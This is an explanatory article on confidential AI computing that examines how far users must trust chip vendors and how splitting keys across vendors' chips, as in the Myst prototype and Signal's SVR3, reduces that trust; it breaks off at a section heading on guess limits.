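# Splitting control among hardware vendors in confidential AI

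## What confidential AI asks its users to trust about the chip vendor

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can compute on them, and whoever runs the machine can then read them. In a cloud data centre, that means the provider's administrators and anyone who breaks into the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into many virtual machines. Confidential computing prevents this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware feature now found in many server chips that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and operating system. A program or virtual machine running under that protection is called an enclave.

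Confidential AI puts a model inside an enclave, which hides the model and its data from the server's owner. A clinic can then send patient notes to a model on rented hardware, and a developer can load secret weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) onto somebody else's server. The user no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the monitoring tools, the other tenants or the staff with administrator passwords. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on one of these technologies, says that a deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one", the vendor that designs the chip.

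### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a hosted model about an embarrassing medical condition. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, use roughly this case to separate two worries: the operator might read the question, and the answer might come from a different program than the one the operator advertises. The second worry adds to the first, because even a private channel doesn't protect the user if the program receiving the prompts forwards them to an insurer. So the user needs evidence of what software is running before sending the question.

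In the factory, the vendor burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The vendor then certifies the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trust in all these certificates depends on one signing key, the vendor's root key. AMD keeps its root key in dedicated security hardware and uses it only to sign an intermediate key for each processor family. It then uses the intermediate key to sign the certificates of individual chips.

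When the operator starts the enclave, a small security processor on the AMD chip measures the software's initial memory one page at a time. For each page, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the page changes. It then hashes that hash together with the page's address, type and permissions and the result of the previous step. The final value is the measurement. Altering a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the measurement. The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show whether it has security holes.

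The enclave then generates a new public and private key pair and asks the chip for an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software is running. An AMD attestation has room for 64 bytes that the enclave chooses. The enclave uses them to commit to its new public key and to a random number from the user. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation. The public key ties the attestation to this enclave, which alone holds the private key needed to decrypt messages encrypted with that public key.

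The user's software, or a service acting for the user, checks the result. The checker follows the certificates from the chip's signature up to its own stored copy of the vendor's root key, looks for revoked certificates, rejects firmware below a minimum version, and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Comparing measurements means little unless the user knows which software produces the expected value. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes running a Google model against another organisation's secret test questions inside an enclave, and relies on reproducible builds for this reason. Anyone can compile the published source code, get exactly the same bits, and so get the same measurement.

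The enclave receives secrets only after its attestation has been checked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes this process for the model's weights. The weights are stored encrypted, and a key management service holds the key to them. The enclave sends the service its attestation, which contains the enclave's public key. The service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key to that public key and sends the encrypted key back. This step is called key release. The prompt can go through a key service in the same way, or the user's software can check the attestation itself and encrypt the prompt directly to the enclave's public key. Either way, the operator's machines carry only ciphertext.

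Inside the enclave, the model multiplies the numbers that represent the prompt by its weights, and both must be unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI inference at scale. The enclave encrypts the answer before sending it back to the user. From key release until the answer is encrypted, the prompt's secrecy depends on the chip keeping everyone else out.

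### Which chip protects what

A hosted model normally needs two kinds of chip, usually from two vendors. The processor comes from Intel or AMD, and its TEE is Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. Both turn a whole virtual machine into an enclave and encrypt its memory with a key the hypervisor never has. Most of the model's arithmetic, though, happens on an accelerator, typically an NVIDIA GPU, and NVIDIA Confidential Computing extends the enclave to that GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA Confidential Computing needs an Intel or AMD enclave beside it, which holds the sensitive code and data first and configures the GPU.

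The enclave and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt the data sent between them. A firewall on the GPU keeps the host out of the memory region where the model runs and the GPU's compute engines handle plaintext. NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, while the later B100 encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025).

The GPU produces its own attestation, which the verifier checks together with the processor's. It relies on a key burned into the chip, a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root, and a list of 64 measurement records. The verifier compares these records with reference values that it downloads from NVIDIA, and the firmware they describe is largely closed. NVIDIA therefore supplies the chip's identity, its firmware and the values used to check that the firmware is correct.

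Speed is no longer much of an objection to confidential AI. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on one server with and without the Intel TDX and NVIDIA protections. The protections reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent for well-configured inference, 10 to 13 percent for training on eight GPUs, and 30 to 40 percent for poorly configured software.

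Using two vendors in one machine adds a party that can fail, even though it may look like a division of trust. The prompt passes in plaintext through the processor and then the GPU, so a failure at either company is enough to expose it.

### Four ways for a vendor to fail

Threat models for confidential AI tend to leave out the chip vendor. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists seven parties to a deployment, from the model provider to the end user, with what each one controls and what each one may not see, but it does not list the chip designer. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a proposal for tying enclaves to known data centres, explicitly assumes that Intel and AMD issue authentic root keys and microcode (the replaceable low-level instructions inside a processor) and that no updates are malicious. According to Asad and colleagues, users of AMD's version of confidential computing must trust that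 the silicon has no backdoors, that AMD keeps its root keys safe, that the security processor's firmware has no exploitable holes, and that AMD's server issues authentic certificates.

These assumptions can break in four ways, which give an attacker different things.

| Vendor failure | Exposes data in a genuine enclave? | Fakes attestations? | Does the vendor choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design flaw | Yes, if it breaks the isolation of memory | Yes, if it leaks a chip's signing key | No |
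| Deliberate backdoor | Yes, if the vendor builds it to | Yes, if the vendor builds it to | Yes |
| Stolen signing key | Only if the key signs firmware | Yes | No |
| Signature or firmware update under legal compulsion | Yes, through an update | Yes, through either | Under duress |

A faked attestation harms the user without touching any real enclave. An attacker who holds a certified signing key can run an ordinary, unprotected program, write a report containing the measurement of the proper software, and sign it. The report passes every check. If the attacker can also redirect the traffic, which is easy for a cloud operator, the user's software encrypts the next prompt to a key the attacker holds. A key service will also release the key to the model's weights, and that key decrypts every encrypted copy of them the attacker has already collected. A forged signature does not reveal the memory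 keys of enclaves that are already running, because those keys come from a random number generator inside the chip. Allen and colleagues likewise say that a vendor working with a spy agency could slip a fake enclave into a network, but could not necessarily decrypt a real one that is already running.

Some design flaws let the host read an enclave's memory, and others leak the key that signs attestations. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract the seed of the signing keys from one generation of AMD server chips. Intel's older SGX technology kept its attestation key in a privileged enclave, and *SoK*, an academic overview of TEE designs by Li, Yang and colleagues, mentions several attacks that obtained the key from there.

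A deliberate backdoor can do anything an accidental flaw can do, and whoever plants it chooses what it does. Someone other than the vendor's management could plant it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list planted flaws alongside accidental ones as risks, and give the example of an intruder who alters the vendor's source code. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, extend the concern to everyone who handles the hardware, from manufacturing through assembly to deployment. Trask and colleagues find some reassurance in the closed firmware being identical for every user, so that an operator cannot aim it at a particular victim. That seems right for the operator, but the vendor could sign a second build for one machine. AMD's attestation identifies firmware by version number, and nothing would stop the vendor from giving the second build the same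 number as the first.

The damage a stolen signing key can do depends on what the key signs. A thief who has the keys behind the chip certificates can certify chips that do not exist and attest to anything in their name. Some cloud providers do not want attestations to reveal which physical chip did the work, so AMD offers them an alternative signing key and keeps the seeds for it. A thief who obtained those seeds could presumably forge attestations without opening a chip. Losing a firmware key is worse, because a thief who also controls a server could load firmware that copies out the enclave's memory while the chip goes on producing valid attestations.

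A government could also use the law to force a chip vendor to provide either a certificate for a fake chip, which would let an agency impersonate an enclave, or a signed update, which would let it break into real ones. Large companies receive broadly similar demands. Knodel and colleagues cite reports from February 2025 that the British government had ordered Apple to give it access to users' encrypted backups.

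### Would a vendor risk its reputation?

The usual argument for trusting the chip vendor is commercial. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar, who develops a tool that checks the attestations of one private AI service, considers whether Intel might give such a service the keys to sign any attestation it liked. He doesn't expect Intel to agree, because the AI services are tiny compared with Intel and, if the scheme were discovered, "the hardware vendor's reputation would be destroyed". Trask and colleagues argue similarly that the cloud provider and chip vendor would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantee, and that a user who thinks they have too little reason to do so can have very high confidence in the enclave.

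This argument is persuasive against the threat Bednar has in mind. A chipmaker sells to the whole industry and would gain almost nothing by helping one small customer spy on its users. Putting a backdoor in every chip would be even riskier, because any researcher who bought a chip could look for it.

But the fear of ruin only restrains a vendor that is deciding whether to cheat and expects to be caught. Design flaws are unintentional, and Bednar names security bugs as the other way to break an enclave and says they have happened. A signing key can also be stolen from a vendor with good intentions. A vendor under legal compulsion does decide whether to comply, but a state can punish it for refusing. The vendor might also reasonably expect its customers to forgive obeying a court more easily than making a private deal.

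A forged attestation or a backdoor may also go undetected. A forgery can be sent to one user, once, and it passes every test that user knows how to run. Allen and colleagues think a fake enclave could join a network "potentially without detection". A researcher who found a hole in the chip would still struggle to tell who put it there. Vendors have survived the disclosure of many accidental flaws, so a backdoor that looks like a mistake may do its author no more harm than a mistake would. Outsiders also have little information about the chip. When Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers of an H100 in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public documentation explains what each one does.

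Users cannot avoid trusting the vendor by checking more carefully, because every check relies on the vendor's root key. In some systems, the vendor also runs the service that does the checking. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a platform on which anonymous strangers supply the servers. Intel's Trust Authority service takes part in the attestation that must succeed before an Intel enclave on that platform receives its decryption keys.

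The remaining option is to add other vendors so that the system stays confidential when any one vendor fails, whether through error, malice, theft or a court order. A single vendor has power over the prompt when a key service accepts its attestation and again when its chip holds the plaintext. Dividing a key among chips from different vendors addresses the first problem, but it protects a secret only until somebody uses it. To keep the secret from every vendor during use, the chips have to divide the computation too.

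## Splitting a key among chips from different vendors

Majority voting among chips protects the correctness of an answer, but it does not keep a key secret. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer runs each calculation on three processors and takes a majority vote, so a single faulty processor cannot steer the plane. If three vendors' chips each held a copy of a key, however, an attacker could steal it from any one of them. Each chip should instead hold a part of the key that is useless without the others.

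### Sharing a secret with a straight line

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to split a key that is still in general use. The method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is the number 7. Whoever splits it works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, and picks a second number at random between 0 and 16, say 5. The two numbers define the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Three chips each receive the value of the line at a different point:

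- The first chip gets f(1) = 12.
- The second gets f(2) = 17, which leaves a remainder of 0.
- The third gets f(3) = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5.

So the shares are 12, 0 and 5, and any two of them recover the secret. Between the first two, the line goes from 12 to 0 in one step, so its slope is −12, which is the same as 5 modulo 17. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7. As a single formula, this is f(0) = 2 × f(1) − f(2) = 24 − 0 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The multipliers 2 and −1 depend only on which chips take part, and chips use them again when they decrypt together.

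Suppose the first chip's vendor reads its share, 12, and tries to work out the secret. A secret of 3 with a slope of 9 would produce that share, but so would a secret of 11 with a slope of 1. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the vendor learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has. A real system replaces 17 with a prime number of about 256 bits, which makes guessing the secret infeasible too.

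To require more shares, the splitter uses a polynomial with more random coefficients. Any t + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree t, but t points give no information about its value at zero. TU Berlin's *Shamir's Secret Sharing* derives both recovery and secrecy from this fact. The scheme's threshold, t, is the largest number of compromised shareholders it tolerates. A 2-of-3 scheme uses a line, so t = 1, and a 3-of-3 scheme uses a parabola, so t = 2.

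### How many vendors should have to agree

Shamir had in mind "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate, which fairly describes competing chip vendors. He also saw that if everyone must consent, any one member can stop the group from acting.

Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 probability of compromising each vendor's chips over the life of a key, independently of the others. A 2-of-3 scheme leaks the key if exactly two vendors are compromised, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, or if all three are, with probability 0.001, for a total of 0.028. A 3-of-3 scheme leaks the key only if all three are compromised, with probability 0.001. For availability, suppose each vendor's machines are up 99% of the time, independently of the others. A 2-of-3 service runs when at most one vendor is down, while a 3-of-3 service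 needs all three to be up.

| Arrangement | Chance the key leaks | Time the service is up | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on one vendor's chip | 0.1 | 99% | 3.7 days |
| Full copy on each of three vendors' chips | 0.271 | 99.9999% | about 30 seconds |
| 2-of-3 shares | 0.028 | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |
| 3-of-3 shares | 0.001 | 97.03% | 10.8 days |

The 2-of-3 scheme is the natural default because it makes both leaks and outages less likely than relying on a single vendor. Going to 3-of-3 makes a leak 28 times less likely but causes almost 11 days of outages a year. Someone guarding a very valuable secret might still choose it, because a leak, unlike an outage, can't be undone. But if one vendor's chips fail permanently, a 3-of-3 key is lost unless the owner has a backup.

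The table assumes three equally good vendors. If one vendor fails with probability 0.01 and the other two each fail with probability 0.3, a 2-of-3 scheme leaks with probability 0.094, about nine times the probability for the good vendor alone, because the two weaker vendors' shares are enough to recover the key. A 3-of-3 scheme is never more likely to leak than its best vendor alone. All these figures assume that vendors fail independently, and vendors that share designs, suppliers or bugs will do worse than the figures suggest.

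### The chip that makes the key

Shamir's scheme starts with a party who knows the whole secret, called the dealer in *Shamir's Threshold Scheme* (Blakley and Kabatiansky, 2011). If the dealer is a program on one vendor's chip that generates a key, hands out three shares and deletes the original, that vendor has a chance to take the key before it is split.

If each vendor has a 0.1 probability of being compromised, a 3-of-3 scheme with a dealer leaks the key with probability 0.1, the same as an unsplit key, because compromising the dealer's vendor is enough. A 2-of-3 scheme also leaks the key if the other two vendors are both compromised, which raises the probability to 0.109, slightly worse than not splitting the key.

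The vendor can build a random number generator whose output it can predict, then work out the key later without having to smuggle it out of the chip. In slides for a talk titled *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis points out that a customer who receives a public key from such a chip can't tell that the key is bad.

Honest mistakes have had the same effect. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how one widely used chip generated the prime numbers for its RSA keys. Anyone with enough computing time could derive an affected private key from the public one. Švenda (2023) estimates in the lecture *JavaCard optimizations, Secure Multiparty Computation* that 1 to 2 billion chips had the flaw. Splitting one of those keys among other vendors' chips would not have protected it, because an attacker could derive it without the shares.

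Švenda's other example is the YubiKey 4, a login token that derives its keys for separate websites from one master key. The manufacturer inserts the master key at the factory, and anyone who kept a copy could derive the same keys. A research design called True2F deals with this by mixing in randomness from the user's browser, and the browser can verify that this was done. With True2F, a login takes 57 milliseconds instead of 23.

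The safer course is for the chips to generate the key together, so that no chip ever holds all of it.

### Generating a key on three chips at once

In *A Touch of Evil*, Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017) built Myst, a device that splits a key among chips from different vendors. Myst is a hardware security module, which stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Commercial modules normally rely on their chips being sound. Myst is built from smart card chips, and its designers assumed that most of them might be bad.

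In the threat model, the attacker can plant flaws in some of the chips but not all, because compromising all of them would mean getting into every manufacturer's supply chain. The compromised chips can work together, reveal everything they hold, produce predictable random numbers or stop working. The attacker also controls the wiring and the controller that carries messages between the chips, so the chips sign their messages and encrypt the secret ones. Each group needs at least one uncompromised chip, but nobody has to know which one.

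The model treats sabotage and error alike, which was sensible given the evidence at the time. According to *A witch-hunt for trojans in our chips*, on the blog Bentham's Gaze, nobody had yet found malicious circuitry in a commercial or military chip. The known trojans were in firmware, and most of the flaws looked like honest mistakes.

Myst still requires trust in the people who write the cards' software and the operator who chooses the cards. It also carries out requests from any computer on its list of authorised hosts. Malware that takes over such a host can freely request decryptions and signatures, but it can't extract the key.

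The arithmetic uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can add together. Everyone agrees on a starting point G. Adding G to itself x times gives x·G, which is quick to compute and infeasible to reverse. A private key is a number x, and its public key is the point x·G. Myst depends on these multiples adding up in the ordinary way, for example 4·G + 9·G = 13·G.

To make a key, a group of three chips goes through five steps:

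1. Each chip picks a random number xᵢ, keeps it secret and computes the point Yᵢ = xᵢ·G.
2. Each chip sends the others a hash of its point. The hash is a commitment: it hides the point but prevents the chip from changing it later.
3. Once a chip has everybody's hashes, it reveals its point.
4. Each chip compares the revealed points with the hashes and stops if any of them don't match.
5. Each chip adds the three points to get the group's public key, Y.

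The private key is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and no machine computes that sum. If even one of the three shares is properly random, so is the sum, and a chip with a broken random number generator does no harm. Because the key is the sum of all three shares, all three chips have to take part whenever anyone uses it. Mavroudis and colleagues chose this design for maximum secrecy and mention established protocols that would let fewer chips use the key.

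The scheme fails without the commitments. For example, on a toy curve where the multiples of G repeat after 17, two honest chips pick 4 and 9 and reveal 4·G and 9·G. A malicious third chip waits for both points, chooses 6 as the group's private key, and publishes 6·G − 4·G − 9·G, which it can calculate from the two points without knowing 4 or 9. When the group adds the three points, the honest contributions cancel and the public key is 6·G, so the third chip's vendor has the entire private key. Dufka, Sedlacek and Švenda (2022) call this a rogue-key attack in *SHINE*. Commitments prevent it because the third chip has to fix its point before it sees the others. It can still refuse to reveal its point, but that only stops the process, and the operator will notice.

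### Decrypting and signing without assembling the key

Myst uses ElGamal encryption. To encrypt a message M, which is a point on the curve, the sender picks a random number r and sends two points, C₁ = r·G and C₂ = M + r·Y. Encryption needs only the public key, so it doesn't involve the chips.

To decrypt, the recipient subtracts r·Y from C₂. The recipient doesn't know r, but can use the private key x to compute x·C₁, which equals r·Y. In Myst, the three chips each compute part of this product. The host sends them C₁. Each chip checks that the request comes from an authorised host, computes −xᵢ·C₁ and returns the result encrypted to the host. The host adds the three results to C₂ to get M. It learns nothing useful about the xᵢ, because recovering xᵢ from xᵢ·C₁ is the same infeasible reversal as before.

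The same method works with Shamir's shares. In the earlier example, the private key was 7 and the first two chips held 12 and 0. They return 12·C₁ and 0·C₁. The host applies the multipliers 2 and −1 and gets 24·C₁, which on the toy curve equals 7·C₁. The host now has the point it needs for decryption, without any machine holding the key 7. Any two of the three chips can do this.

A malicious chip can spoil a decryption by returning nonsense. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest making each chip attach a zero-knowledge proof that it used its real share. The proof doesn't reveal the share.

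Myst signs with a variant of the Schnorr scheme. In ordinary Schnorr, the signer picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, computes R = r·G, and hashes R with the message to get a number e. The signature is the pair (e, s), where s = r − x·e. Anyone can check it by computing s·G + e·Y, which equals R if the signature is valid, and confirming that hashing this point with the message gives e.

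The formula for s contains only a subtraction and a multiplication by a public number, so it is easy to split among the chips. Each chip uses its own nonce rᵢ and returns rᵢ − xᵢ·e, and the host adds up the answers. To save time, the chips give the host a numbered stock of points rᵢ·G in advance, and each chip rejects any request to reuse a number. Reusing a nonce would reveal the chip's share xᵢ, because the two answers would differ by xᵢ times the difference between the two values of e, and dividing by that difference gives xᵢ.

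Dufka and colleagues report that, even with that precaution, preparing nonces in advance left Myst open to an attack from 2019. If an attacker can keep many signing sessions open at once and knows the honest chip's nonce points beforehand, it can choose its own contributions so that the honest chip's answers combine into a signature on a message that chip never agreed to sign. Myst's published security proof covers only a small, fixed number of signatures, but the prototype prepared thousands of nonces. The attack doesn't expose the key shares or affect decryption, which uses no nonces.

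### What the prototype measured

Mavroudis and colleagues express Myst's protection as Pr[secure] = 1 − pᵏ, where p is the probability that a chip is bad and k is the number of chips, each from a different foundry, that must cooperate. With p = 0.1 and three chips, the group is secure with probability 0.999, which matches the 3-of-3 row of the table. A fourth chip from another foundry would raise that to 0.9999. The cost grows in proportion to k, while the risk shrinks exponentially. Mavroudis and colleagues concede that there is no accepted way to measure p and that a company buying chips off the shelf can't easily estimate it, so the practical way for the company to reduce its risk is to increase k.

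The prototype was a circuit board with 120 smart card chips in 40 groups of three. A decryption took 119 milliseconds and a signature about 517, not counting the time to prepare nonces. These times hardly changed as the researchers enlarged a group from one chip to ten, and the overhead for decryption stayed below 0.8%. Generating a key is slower because the chips have to exchange messages. Using three chips instead of one added 303 milliseconds, and each further chip added about 90. With all 40 groups working, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second.

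The tiny overhead refers to waiting time. The chips in a group work simultaneously, so a user waits no longer for three answers than for one. But each decryption occupies three chips, so the board could perform roughly three times as many if each of its 120 chips held a whole key and worked alone. That loss is modest given how inexpensive the chips are. Mavroudis puts the cost of a smart card at $1 to $20, against more than $10,000 for a conventional hardware security module, and suggests that a hobbyist could build a small version for about $60.

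The paper describes each group as three cards from different manufacturers. All 40 groups had the same mix, so k for the whole board is 3, however many chips it carries. The paper acknowledges that a malicious manufacturer would therefore have a card in every group and could shut down all 40 at once. It lists five companies with their own foundries as possible suppliers, including NXP, Samsung and Infineon, but doesn't name the cards used.

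Other material about the project doesn't settle whether the three supply chains were independent. Enigma Bridge, the company that developed the board, advises customers on its product page *SIMONA* to "use one type of smart cards", which would remove the diversity, but this advice is for a commercial encryption service and doesn't describe the experiment. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the *Myst* project description calls the published code a technology demonstrator that needs one or more real cards, with software simulating the remaining participants. The sources also differ on the chips' security grade. The paper gives them Level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140-2, while one of Mavroudis's slides labels them Level 3. The timings are good evidence that the protocols run quickly on cheap chips, but the independence of the supply chains rests on the paper's description.

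### Threshold cryptography since Myst

Cryptographers soon fixed the problem with nonces. One fix reuses the method from key generation. Signers exchange hashes of their nonce points before revealing them, which adds a round of messages. Two newer schemes, MuSig2 and FROST, avoid the extra round. Each signer publishes more than one nonce point, and the signers combine them using multipliers that they compute by hashing all the points and the message. If an attacker changes a point or the message, the combined nonce changes unpredictably, so the 2019 attack fails. The extra arithmetic is demanding for a smart card, so Dufka and colleagues designed a lighter scheme, SHINE, and ran it on five card models.

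Chips running SHINE can also sign jointly with chips running some other Schnorr protocols, through a go-between that nobody has to trust. Each vendor's chip could then run different code, so one programming error would be less likely to break all of them.

FROST also allows any threshold, whereas Myst's signing needed every chip. It now has a public specification, RFC 9591, as Least Authority notes in *Ensuring the Secure Use of the FROST Protocol*. In *Enabling Efficient Threshold Signature Computation via Java Card API*, Dufka and Švenda (2023) got it running on current smart cards without proprietary libraries. They describe this as the first open smart card implementation of a threshold protocol that supports an arbitrary threshold. A 2-of-3 version of Myst's signing is therefore feasible. Decryption needed fewer changes, and 2-of-3 decryption needs the same operation that FROST relies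 on, multiplying a curve point by a secret number.

Some split keys are already in everyday use. Smart-ID, a signature service in the Baltic states, Belgium and Iceland, divides an RSA key between the user's phone and a server, and both must take part in each signature. It has more than three million users, according to *Universally Composable Server Supported Signatures for Smartphones*.

ECDSA, the most widely used elliptic curve signature, has been harder to split among chips. According to CHESS, an Estonian and Czech research project, the ECDSA signing formula multiplies two secret values, so the chips can't just add up their separate answers as they do with Schnorr. The protocols that get around this are complicated, and programmers make mistakes implementing them. In 2022, the security firm Verichains tested popular implementations and found that most allowed an attacker to extract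 the key, even though they had passed several security audits. This is a strong argument for using Schnorr in a new system that is free to choose its signature scheme.

A large quantum computer could one day break both Schnorr and ElGamal. ML-DSA, the US standard for signatures that resist such machines, is harder to split because its secret numbers have to stay small, and Shamir's multipliers make them large. One remedy hides the large numbers under random noise, but the signatures are then about five times the normal size and no longer fit the standard. Better options exist for groups of up to eight signers, which would be enough for any plausible set of chip vendors. The quantum threat is more urgent for encrypted files than for signatures, because a thief can copy a file today and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

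### The key to a model's weights

A model developer could use a group of chips like Myst's as the key service that releases the weights. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, far too much for smart cards to decrypt. The developer would therefore encrypt the weights with a symmetric key, encrypt that key to the group's public key Y, and store the encrypted weights and encrypted key on the operator's disks. Key release would then work as it does with a single key service, except that chips from three vendors would each check the enclave and send it one part of the decryption. The enclave would combine the parts. An enclave needs the key only when it starts, so a wait of 119 milliseconds hardly matters.

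The chips can generate the key pair behind Y together, as Myst does. But the machine that encrypts the weights has to know the symmetric key. That machine already holds the weights in plaintext, so its vendor has to be trusted while it encrypts them.

A predictable random number generator would let the vendor, or anyone else who learned how to predict it, unlock any encrypted copy of the weights, even one found years later. Myst's procedure for random numbers prevents this. Each chip sends the encrypting machine a random string, encrypted so that a bad chip can't read the others' strings before choosing its own. The machine combines all the strings and hashes the result, and the key is unpredictable as long as at least one chip is honest.

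If a developer has already encrypted the weights with a key from a single vendor's chip, splitting that key now won't secure them against the vendor, which may have had the key from the beginning. The developer has to create a new key and encrypt the weights again. Any old encrypted copies that somebody kept will stay exposed.

Splitting also protects this key less than it would a signing key. An attacker who hijacks an authorised host can forge signatures only while the access lasts, but one who decrypts the weights once can keep the symmetric key, or the weights themselves, permanently.

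The enclave still holds the weights in plaintext while the model runs, even if the key is split among several vendors' chips. If each vendor's security fails independently with probability 0.1, a key split 3-of-3, so that all three shares are needed to rebuild it, leaks from storage with probability 0.001. But a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU exposes the running model with probability 0.19, because a failure by either company is enough. Only computing on shares of the weights, without ever combining them, would reduce the risk to the running model.

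## Signal's key recovery service across three kinds of enclave

Myst was a laboratory prototype on a custom circuit board. The nonprofit that makes the encrypted messaging app Signal applied the same principle to rented cloud servers, with capacity for more than 500 million users.

The service helps users who lose their phones recover their account settings, contact lists and group memberships. Signal can't read this data, so it can't just send it to a new phone. The app can store an encrypted copy on Signal's servers, but the user then needs a way to recover the decryption key, and most people won't remember much more than a short PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values. Signal's *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* explains that slowing down each guess can't protect a sufficiently weak PIN, so the system has to limit the number of guesses.

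Some machine has to count the guesses, and whoever controls that machine could reset the count. Apple, Google and WhatsApp therefore rely on secure hardware to enforce the limit, as did earlier versions of Signal's service. Each of these systems uses a single type of hardware, so one flaw could expose many users' keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), a version that divides each user's secret among three types of secure hardware. Its servers form three trust domains, and the designers assume that a single failure would compromise all the machines in a domain.

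| Trust domain | Who designs the TEE | Who runs the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX in Azure | Intel | Microsoft |
| AMD SEV-SNP in Google Cloud | AMD | Google |
| Nitro in AWS | Amazon | Amazon |

Nitro is Amazon's system for isolating virtual machines. If Intel or AMD faked an attestation, it would still need somebody to redirect users' traffic to the fake enclave. Amazon could do both, so a government would need to compel only Amazon. The Nitro domain isn't fully separate from Intel either. The paper's tests ran Nitro on Amazon's m5.xlarge servers, which have Intel processors, so a flaw in those processors might affect two of the three domains.

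Signal writes the software and rents the servers in all three clouds. Connell and colleagues considered dividing the work among independent organisations, but found that reliable, trustworthy ones are expensive and hard to find. The enclaves therefore have to keep out Signal's own administrators as well as the cloud providers and outside hackers.

### How much of SVR3 Signal uses

When the paper appeared in July 2024, Signal had rolled out part of the system to millions of users and was still deploying the rest. The previous version, SVR2, copied data between servers the same way as SVR3, but only in a single trust domain of Intel SGX enclaves. Signal's *Releases*, the change notes for the software library inside its apps, list support for production SVR3 enclaves that year.

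Signal then seems to have withdrawn SVR3. In January 2025, it removed a "deprecated" field for SVR3 credentials from its server code, and later that year it added new SVR2 enclaves to the library. The iPhone app stores login details for account recovery using *SVRAuthCredentialStorage.swift* (2023), which handled only SVR2 credentials in a copy from April 2026. Account recovery therefore appears to depend on Intel SGX alone again.

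In July 2025, Signal added a related service for message backups, SVR-B, to its server code. The backups depend on a 64-character recovery key that the user's device generates (jimio, 2025, *Introducing Signal Secure Backups*), and the PIN plays no part in encrypting them. Connell (2026), in *Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups*, explains that the enclaves hold material for a second secret, a forward secrecy token, which the app mixes into each backup's encryption key. The app replaces the token when it makes a new backup, so a thief who later learns the recovery key still can't open old copies. Connell calls the service "a new deployment of our existing system" but doesn't say whether its enclaves come from more than one vendor.

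SVR3 is good evidence that engineers can build such a system for a mass-market app at low cost, but much weaker evidence that an organisation will want to keep three vendors' enclaves running for years.

### Storing and recovering a secret

The obvious design, in which each domain holds one Shamir share and releases it to anyone with the right PIN, would fail if an attacker broke into a single domain. Each domain would need the PIN, or something derived from it, to check what users enter. The attacker could therefore work out the PIN by trying all 10,000 possibilities, then use it to collect the other two shares.

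SVR3 instead uses password-protected secret sharing, in which the servers help check a PIN they never see. Each domain keeps a random number k for each user. The user's app hashes the PIN to a point P on an elliptic curve, picks a random number r and sends the domain r·P. The domain multiplies this by k and returns the result. The app removes r, which leaves k·P, and hashes that point to get a mask, a string of random-looking bits.

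On the earlier toy curve, where multiples repeat after 17, suppose r = 3 and k = 5. The domain receives 3·P and returns 15·P. The app multiplies this by 6, because 3 × 6 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. The result is 90·P, which equals 5·P, the point the app needed. The domain received only one random-looking point, which any other PIN could also have produced with a different r. Cryptographers call this exchange an oblivious pseudorandom function.

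To store a secret, the app goes through these steps:

1. It proves to an authentication server that it belongs to the account, and receives a token. On a new phone, the user does this with a code sent by text message. The authentication server knows nothing about the PIN.
2. It uses the token to open an encrypted channel to one server in each domain. It checks the server's attestation against the measurements built into the app, and disconnects if they don't match.
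3. Each domain generates a fresh k for the user and answers one request, which gives the app three masks.
4. The app splits the secret into three shares and hides each one under a different mask.

A masked share is useless without its mask. To recover the secret, the app repeats the exchange using the PIN the user enters, removes the masks and combines the shares. A wrong PIN produces wrong masks, so recovery fails on the phone, and the servers can't tell whether the guess was correct.

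The domains never communicate with each other, which is partly why Connell and colleagues chose this scheme over a faster one that needs less arithmetic. The faster scheme requires a joint setup among the servers, so a security upgrade in one cloud could force Signal to redeploy all three. Communication between the domains would also be difficult to secure when the attacker might be one of Signal's own administrators.

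### The limit on guesses

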